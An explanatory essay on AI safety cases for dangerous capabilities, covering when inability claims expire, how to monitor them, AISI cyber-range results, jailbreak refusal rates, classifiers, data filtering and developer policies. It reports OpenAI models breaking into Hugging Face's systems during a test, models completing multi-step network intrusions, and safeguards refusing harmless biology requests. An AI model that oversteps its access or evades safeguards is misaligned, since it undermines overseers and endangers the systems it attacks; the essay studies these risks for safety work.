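The companies' own plans give some idea of how much the dates have changed. Both had expected to finish moving their systems to the new standards several years from now, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

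Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The systems had therefore never been as hard to break as cryptographers calculated, because the calculations were based on the best published attack. The estimated difficulty seemed close to a hard limit, but it depended partly on nobody having found a better attack.

The expiry formula can't predict such a discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut removed 40 bits of work from a system designed to require 112. The attacker's cost would immediately fall about a trillionfold, a drop that would take almost 11 years at 13-fold a year. The attack would still need $2^{72}$ steps, which a rich government could manage but a hobbyist could not. A system that started with 256 bits would be far out of reach even after losing 40. A large margin can therefore protect against a partial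 shortcut, but no margin helps if the shortcut removes nearly all the work.

AI developers have less reason to rule out shortcuts than cryptographers had. Specialists spent decades trying to break the main cryptographic systems and publishing their results, and they still missed these weaknesses. A red team may have only weeks with a new model, and could miss a shortcut such as a better scaffold or training method. A developer can calculate an expiry date from falling prices, but should state separately that the date assumes nobody finds a much better method. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) draws a similar lesson for cryptography, that being able to change algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them.

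Changing encryption algorithms doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it once they can. A cipher therefore has to hold for as long as the messages encrypted with it need to stay secret. Similarly, a developer who publishes a model's weights needs a safety claim that will hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

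## Monitoring the claim after the decision

An expiry date depends on a forecast, and forecasts about AI have often been wrong, so a developer has to keep checking the conditions that its inability claim relies on until that date. It should also decide beforehand which results would reopen the case, because staff have strong reasons to explain away a bad result once a product depends on the claim.

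One example is the claim that the $1,000 attacker, who has no security training, has less than a 5% chance of using the developer's hosted model to take over an up-to-date water, power or hospital system. Suppose the developer supported this claim with 2,900 automated runs against a realistic copy of a water company's network, all of which failed.

### What to watch

Only the developer knows about every change to a hosted model, so it should retest before adding a tool, training the model further or allowing it more computing. Outsiders also write better scaffolds without telling anyone, so the developer should try the best available ones about once a month. These tests can be much smaller than the original, and 50 runs at $20 each cost $1,000. The claim requires a success rate below about one in a thousand. At that rate, 50 runs would produce at least one takeover only 5% of the time, so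 a single takeover is a good reason to reopen the case.

Small tests often miss real changes, though. If the success rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, a test of 50 runs would miss the change about 60% of the time, and three such tests would all miss it 22% of the time. Small tests can also raise false alarms. If the rate stayed at 0.1%, a year of monthly tests would still have a 45% chance of producing at least one takeover. An alarm should usually be followed by a larger test.

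Prices are easier to follow, since companies publish them, but they can fall quickly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of hacking tasks that two models solved every time. Each task cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later. At Epoch AI's average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, that drop would have taken about 18 months. The saving may be smaller on tasks that either model sometimes failed, which the comparison leaves out.

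Rival models matter even to a claim about one model, because an attacker can use several models together. Also, if a rival that did no better on the original tests than the model in question later takes over the copy network, those tests probably missed an important skill.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. If a gap of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce such a large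 jump. According to Aspen Digital, AISI and CAISI tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in the summer and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

A developer can look for attacks in the logs of a hosted model, and government cyber agencies hear from victims, but both may notice a trend late. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still saw no corresponding rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These reports don't all measure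 the same thing, but a developer who relied on them might have learned of the change about two months after it began.

The Centre added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. They were working faster and more cheaply, using hacking software originally meant for defensive tests. These incidents are therefore weak evidence against a claim that AI can't make an unskilled person skilled, but they matter a great deal to any claim about the number of attacks.

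One confirmed takeover by an untrained attacker wouldn't refute the example claim either. If each attacker has a 5% chance of success, about one in every 20 will succeed. But the developer would rarely know how many people had tried, so it should still reopen the case.

The claim also assumes that the target has current security updates, which is getting harder to achieve. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October, according to a speech quoted in Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. If hospitals can't install fixes that quickly, the claim may stay true but apply to very few of them. The developer would then need a new claim that covers systems that lack current updates.

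Finally, the developer has to check that its tests still distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. The complete set of checks for the $1,000 attacker might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| What to watch | Who can see it | How often | Result that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with new tools, scaffolds or training | The developer | Before each change, and monthly | One takeover of the copy network in 50 runs |
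| Price of a run | Anyone | Monthly | Below $20, so that $1,000 buys more than 50 runs |
| Rival and open-weight models | Government testers, other developers | At each major release | A model that did no better on the original tests takes over the copy network |
| Real incidents | The developer's security staff, cyber agencies | Weekly | One confirmed takeover by an untrained person using the model |
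| Defences | Operators of the systems, cyber agencies | Every three months | More than a tenth of operators lack current updates |
| The tests | The developer, outside evaluators | Each round of testing | The newest models pass more than 90% of the exercises, or none |

### Dynamic safety cases

A list of checks doesn't show which part of the argument a bad result affects. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to link results to the argument. In other industries, engineers typically write a safety case before a product is used and rarely update it, partly because revising one by hand is expensive. Cârlan and colleagues want developers to write the argument in a form that software can check, and to attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit. When the measurement crosses the limit, the software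 flags the claim that depends on it, and people decide what to do.

Suppose the price of a run falls from $20 to $2, so that the attacker can afford 500 runs. The indicator flags the premise about the budget. The original test results remain valid, but they no longer support the conclusion. To restore the 5% limit, the developer would have to show a success rate below about one in ten thousand, which takes roughly 29,000 failed runs instead of 2,900. At the new price, these would again cost about $58,000. If the indicator for the tests had passed its limit instead, the developer would need new exercises, and repeating the old ones 29,000 times would waste money.

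The idea of such indicators comes from self-driving cars, where a safety standard, UL 4600, recommends them. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a safety case about hacking, which shows how a developer could connect the parts but not how often the alerts would be right for a model in use. Cars are also easier to monitor this way, because a fleet covers millions of miles and has many near misses to learn from, whereas an AI developer may see no attempts at a biological attack before the first one succeeds.

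An indicator can't flag a premise that nobody wrote down. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and a system that tracked only the model's test scores would not have tested this assumption. It would also miss a route to harm that the red team hadn't thought of. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that getting the initial argument right is still the most important step, particularly for the most severe risks.

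Developers are usually much less specific in their published documents about what would change their minds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Mythos Preview, has a section on observations that could change the company's assessment, but it names no test score or type of incident that would do so. It says only that Anthropic is likely to repeat the analysis for new training runs that could plausibly alter the result. The report relies heavily on evidence that the model has no dangerous goals, which is harder to quantify than a price. But it also relies on the model's limited ability to act covertly, and Anthropic could have named a score at which that part of the argument would no longer hold.

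### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The best public record of this kind of monitoring comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that models try to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

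A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, an improvement at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The later version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on another range, an industrial control system that no model had beaten before, which is stronger evidence of progress.

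These networks had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models. It then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The simulated company has separate networks for corporate, management and research work, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software that detects attacks on individual machines.

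The models started with a connection to the network but no password. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator without any hints. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", as Shanklin reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

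Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- Neither people nor AI systems were watching for the attack or responding to it.
- One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked any security fixes issued from September 2026 onwards.
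- A mistake in setting up a router let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the machines they were supposed to break into first.

The router mistake makes it hard to say whether either model could have got in from outside. But it can't easily explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the comparison model in the same evaluation and still failed. AISI also thought better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results.

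GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker with $1,000 could afford five. A developer who had made the example claim about this model would have to reopen it at once. The claim could still be true, because a real water company may have staff who notice an intruder and cut off access. But it would lack a sound basis until the developer had tested the model against such staff.

OpenAI's models went from failing every run of Zero Energy to completing every run, with no period of occasional success in between. A developer who planned to act when the success rate reached 20% would have acted too late. The Last Ones gave earlier warning because AISI counted the steps each model completed. Those counts showed that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack before any model finished it.

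Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test from September 2026, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December the same model had beaten Zero Energy 11 times. The two results may be compatible, since Irregular and AISI hardened their targets differently and only AISI is known to have made the router mistake. But a safety case that quoted Irregular's finding as a general limit on the model would have needed revising within about three months.

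AISI tested for something close to OpenAI's Critical level, which OpenAI had been unable to rule out for Astra. A model reaches that level if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's results with the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told every organisation to reconsider its risks.

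### Who is obliged to check

AISI chooses which models to test and when. Developers' own obligations come mainly from policies they wrote themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. All 12 mentioned accountability, but those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not specify when or how often the company would evaluate its models. Seven mentioned trying to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. Without this, even frequent testing can be falsely reassuring.

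The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act doesn't set a timetable for retesting. The EU's Code of Practice provides much of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026.

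A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling a model's risks acceptable would no longer hold. It must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, or if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do. Incidents and near misses involving similar models can also require an update. For its most capable models, the company must usually send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

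METR notes that the Code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, with the shortest deadline for major disruption to critical infrastructure. They must normally have outside evaluators test the model, though there are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

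California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess dangerous capabilities, review it at least once a year, and say what would lead them to update it. They must publish a new report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A better scaffold written by someone else wouldn't require a new report, because it isn't a modification by the developer. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

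New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Under the terms that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law otherwise largely follows California's.

Of these texts, the Code comes closest to what an inability claim needs, because it requires a company to act when its argument weakens. A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, which is too late when the claim is about biological weapons.

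### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The earliest of METR's outside reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic also argued that its assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. Such a scope is a useful trigger because any model outside it needs a new assessment.

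In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. It expected Anthropic to change the public version to match the later one. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found fault with the survey of 16 employees. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possible danger of AI substantially speeding up AI research before it could automate all of it. A developer who watches only for full automation would miss this speedup. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning. Its updated review took account of the changes Anthropic planned but still found that the report did not adequately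 support its conclusion.

The May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A month before METR published it, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. An outside review can therefore be careful and correct but be published after the developer has moved on to a model it doesn't cover.

Anthropic also has considerable control over who reviews its work. Its policy requires outside review only under certain conditions, according to AINews. Anthropic's record of changes to the policy shows that an April 2026 revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The trust had not used this power when the August risk report came out, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. GovAI's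 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on what the company says about itself.

### How monitoring fails

Monitoring can fail because nobody is responsible for it. The developer has the usage logs, AISI has the range results, the National Cyber Security Centre hears about attacks, and each hospital knows which updates it has installed. Unless someone puts this information together, each of them may see a small problem and assume that the claim still holds. The developer should name a person who receives all the results and can order a retest without asking the product team. That person should treat an overdue check as an alarm, since otherwise skipping checks would be the easiest way to preserve the claim.

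Open-weight models need monitoring even more, because their developers can't see how people use them. Government testers can do some of this monitoring. But in its study of open-weight models, AISI didn't tailor its methods to get better results from each model, so it thinks it slightly underestimated what the models could do.

A test can also saturate while people still report its scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two groups of hacking tasks in Irregular's tests, and 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. OpenAI then rebuilt ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new version leaves room to measure improvement. The lower score doesn't prove the recent flaws were harder, though, since the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training.

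A test that every model fails is no better for monitoring. Zero Energy was such a test until the Astra models beat it. A developer should keep several tests of different difficulty, so that at least one gives a score in the middle of its range, and should introduce a harder test before scores on the current one reach their limit.

The last kind of failure comes from considering small changes one at a time, as judges and legislators did with small losses of privacy. Suppose a developer retests only when an update improves a model by more than 25% over the previous version. Ten updates of 15% each would never trigger a test, but together they would make the model about four times as capable. If the developer compared each update with the last version it had fully tested, the second update would trigger a test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy took this approach, calling for a new assessment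 when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. It also called for one when six months of improvements in training and elicitation had accumulated.

Small changes can also add up across different checks. In the example claim, if the price of a run halves, the attacker can afford 100 runs and the chance of a takeover rises from just under 5% to about 10%. It also rises to about 10% if the success rate doubles instead, and to 18% if both happen. A developer who allowed each measurement to double before acting would not act in any of these cases, even though the claim would be false in all of them. Besides comparing each measurement with its own limit, the developer should redo the original calculation with the current figures and check whether the result is still below 5%.

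## Replacing the claim when it fails

When an inability claim stops being true, the developer needs another reason to think the model is safe, or must withhold it. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues predicted that safety cases would not rely mainly on inability for long, because models would eventually cross the thresholds. They warned that the alternatives lacked well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on them just as the stakes rose. Early in 2025 Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops safety tests, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported his forecast and the view of METR's Lawrence Chan that the field was "not at all" ready.

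### How the forecasts turned out

Shlegeris's prediction came true for biology within months. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a similar decision by OpenAI about its ChatGPT Agent, and a warning from Google DeepMind that a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its threshold within months. The prediction came true for hacking after about a year, when OpenAI first treated a model as High in that category in February 2026. It took longest for AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in that category in September 2026, but rated GPT-6.2 Astra High two months later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

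OpenAI's models have gone a level further in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical, a rating no earlier model had received. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, but offered no ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the released browser's protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Outside testers at Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so the rating depends heavily on OpenAI's own experiments. The ability has also spread to a cheaper model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol only High in September, but EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Sol is Critical.

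The evidence in biology is less direct. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for the High level. On one of these, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48.4%. Every model had scored below the 36.4% threshold when OpenAI released gpt-oss. Such tests are hard to interpret once a model has learned to refuse. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it would score 90% if every refusal counted as correct. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says laboratory studies with people could still change it.

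Developers still make inability arguments, but about higher levels of capability. OpenAI argues that Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Its evidence is that the model scored below the thresholds on four tests. In one, models predicted how well three bat coronaviruses would enter cells, given different mammals' versions of the protein the viruses attach to. The best Astra version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set the threshold partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and admits that this was difficult. The new claims therefore need the same bounds, tests and expiry dates as the old ones.

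### Proof of danger, or failure to rule it out

A developer can replace an inability argument once it has proof that the model is dangerous, or as soon as it can no longer rule danger out. Suppose the model has a probability *q* of being over the threshold, the safeguards cost *C*, and they would prevent harm worth *D* if it is. Adding them is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{C}{D}$$

If the safeguards would prevent harm worth 50 times their cost, the developer should add them once the probability of that harm reaches 2%. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm. Nobody can estimate the harm from an epidemic well, but it would be enormous, and the first convincing proof of the danger might be an attack.

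Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had proof that the model needed them. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model needed the protections, but wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start finding and fixing their faults. Anthropic also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Insisting on proof would therefore delay protections longest for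 the models near that threshold, where the answer matters most.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to require moderately more computing and occasionally block legitimate requests. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large, this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that the model didn't need them.

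OpenAI also acted before it had proof about Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). If it had waited for confirmation, its staff could have spent more than three weeks working with a Critical model under the older controls.

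One drawback of adding safeguards early is that the developer then has less reason to finish measuring the model, so outsiders may never learn how dangerous it was. A developer that adds safeguards as a precaution should therefore set a date for publishing what it finds.

### What Anthropic's 2026 policy changed

Company safety policies of this kind are voluntary in the United States, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out around the time of the ASL-3 decision. Anthropic could therefore rewrite its policy, which in 2025 committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

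Version 3, introduced in 2026, withdrew that commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new version replaced the fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It also separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic promises to meet the stricter standard alone only while it has a significant lead. If its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises at least to match them. The company argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections.

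This reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one company does little if a less careful rival releases a similar model soon afterwards. But every company can believe that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic will judge the strength of its own argument, and that nothing in the policy now forces it to stop a release. He also regrets that the policy no longer requires the company to stay ready to pause and no longer covers the danger of hacking.

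Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections for essentially all its models and promised regular public risk reports. The reports can't block a release. Holden, whose defence of the policy Mowshowitz discusses, counts this as an advantage, and Mowshowitz accepts that staff may write more candidly when a release doesn't depend on the result. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

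The change matters most when an inability claim has failed and no safeguard is ready. Anthropic had to wait under the old policy, but now its decision can depend on what its competitors are doing.

### Safeguards against misuse

A developer can instead argue that the model is controlled or trustworthy, but these arguments mainly address harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. To stop people from misusing a model, OpenAI trains it to refuse, uses classifiers to block dangerous answers and bans accounts. OpenAI says these measures create "meaningful friction" in biology, reasoning that someone making a weapon would need repeated help with several steps, so a single answer that gets through is less of a concern. That reasoning is weaker for hacking, where one answer may contain a working attack.

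OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 98.2% of those seeking the most severe biological help and 91.5% of those about hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and 59% respectively, but the comparison favors Astra because OpenAI chose prompts that had worked on older models. Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten hacking prompts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once.

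That calculation covers only the model's own refusals. A real attacker also has to get past the classifiers, and may lose the account before making ten attempts. Four outside companies found no serious jailbreak of the complete system. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company then took steps to block them. OpenAI thinks some jailbreaks that work across many requests probably exist for any such model, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

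One layer can also weaken unnoticed while the others still work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version, tested with the classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, and that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault.

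These safeguards also obstruct legitimate users. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%. OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company's monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model has a "significant compute cost".

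None of this friction survives the release of weights, since anyone with a copy can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals.

### Restricting who can use the model

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI released Astra widely but at first limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

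OpenAI measured how much difference the programme makes. Security staff often build a demonstration attack to check that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. But in a broader test of advanced hacking, even approved users got full answers to only 3.5% of requests.

This restriction is close to a hard limit on what that particular model will do for someone without approval. It only slows them down if they can steal an approved account, and OpenAI includes stolen accounts among the threats it plans for. They can also wait for an open-weight model to catch up, so restricting access may give defenders only months of extra time.

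Restricting the model disadvantages defenders who don't get access. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need the model as much as a large company does, but find it harder to prove who they are or meet the conditions. Anthropic, for instance, gave its ASL-3 exemptions for biology to organisations it already had a relationship with. Publishing the weights would end the restriction.

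### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to make the inability claim true again by training a model that never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every training document containing at least two of those terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the term filter would have removed. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

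O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology related to threats. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They lost no measurable ability outside biology.

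Researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps, but the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training have generally failed within a few dozen steps of such an attack. One of them, circuit breaking, retrains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

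The protection failed when the researchers supplied the information with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions and attached to each a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still understand what they read. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the summaries, but every combination of defences failed when the models were given both further training and the information. An attacker who gives a model web search may therefore recover much of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add less.

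Filtering makes misuse harder but not impossible, and the study tested it only against attacks with a small budget. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, whereas OpenAI, in its study of gpt-oss, assumed an attacker who might spend millions of dollars. The test questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Retraining Evo 2 did restore some of the ability that its developers had tried to leave out.

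Still, filtering remains more effective than refusals after the weights are released, because the attacker has to supply knowledge the model lacks. Filtering mainly disadvantages biologists, who get a model that knows less about their subject. A developer that hosts the model can give trusted users a database of the missing material. Filtering looks less promising against hacking, because Mythos Preview's skill came from general ability in coding and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

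### Repairing the targets

Repairing the target protects it no matter which model an attacker uses, so the protection survives the release of a model's weights. A fix is a hard limit on the flaw it repairs, because no number of attempts can exploit that flaw on a machine that has the fix. But the attacker can look for another flaw, so repairs usually only add friction to attacks on the system as a whole.

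AI has made software flaws much faster to find, but people still have to confirm each one, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. If testers find 100 flaws a week in a group of programs and the maintainers can fix 60, more than 2,000 known flaws will remain unfixed after a year, and anyone who obtains the list can use it.

OpenAI's own tests added to the queue. One set of 22 exercises used flaws in real software, all but one previously unknown. OpenAI withheld the names of the affected programs while it reported the flaws to their makers. Astra successfully attacked 10 of the 22 targets. It also found two unknown flaws during a test that was supposed to use only known ones, and several more in the browser and operating system. OpenAI had the model write reports and propose fixes for the browser and operating system flaws. This should save the software's makers some time, but they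 still have to check that each fix works and doesn't break anything else.

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, and Mythos Preview built an attack on one such flaw in Linux in less than a day. A hospital that installs updates once a month could then be exposed for weeks. But installing updates sooner may require staff to take equipment out of service, and an untested update can break it. A developer who relies on repair should therefore measure how many systems have the fixes, since the number of flaws found is a poor guide to how safe those systems are.

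Biology has no equally direct repair, since screening DNA orders doesn't make anyone less vulnerable to a virus.

### When no replacement is ready

Sometimes a model crosses a threshold before any of these protections is good enough. The developer can then delay, release the model more narrowly, or accept the risk and say so.

A developer can delay training or release, as OpenAI has done. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, it restarted the large run it had paused. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to strengthen the safeguards or fix the software the model can attack, and it becomes less useful once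 a rival offers the same ability.

A narrower release can make an inability claim true again. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases for more capable systems may have to cover particular applications instead of general use. For example, a model with no network connection can't attack a network directly. This works only while the developer hosts the model, and the developer must reopen the safety case whenever a customer asks for another tool.

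Other industries commonly accept some risks. They often divide risks into three bands: those that are unacceptable, those that need no further work, and those in between, which the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce. An AI developer that accepts a risk should state how likely and severe it thinks the harm is, who approved the decision and when they will review it. A developer that argues its rivals' models are just as dangerous should still state the total risk, because several companies could each add a little risk and use the same excuse.

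Mowshowitz would require the board, the trust, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to approve any substantial increase in capability, whatever competitors are doing. But none of them represents most of the people a mistake would harm, which is a good reason to publish the decision before the release. If the weights are open, objections made after the release may come too late to make a difference.
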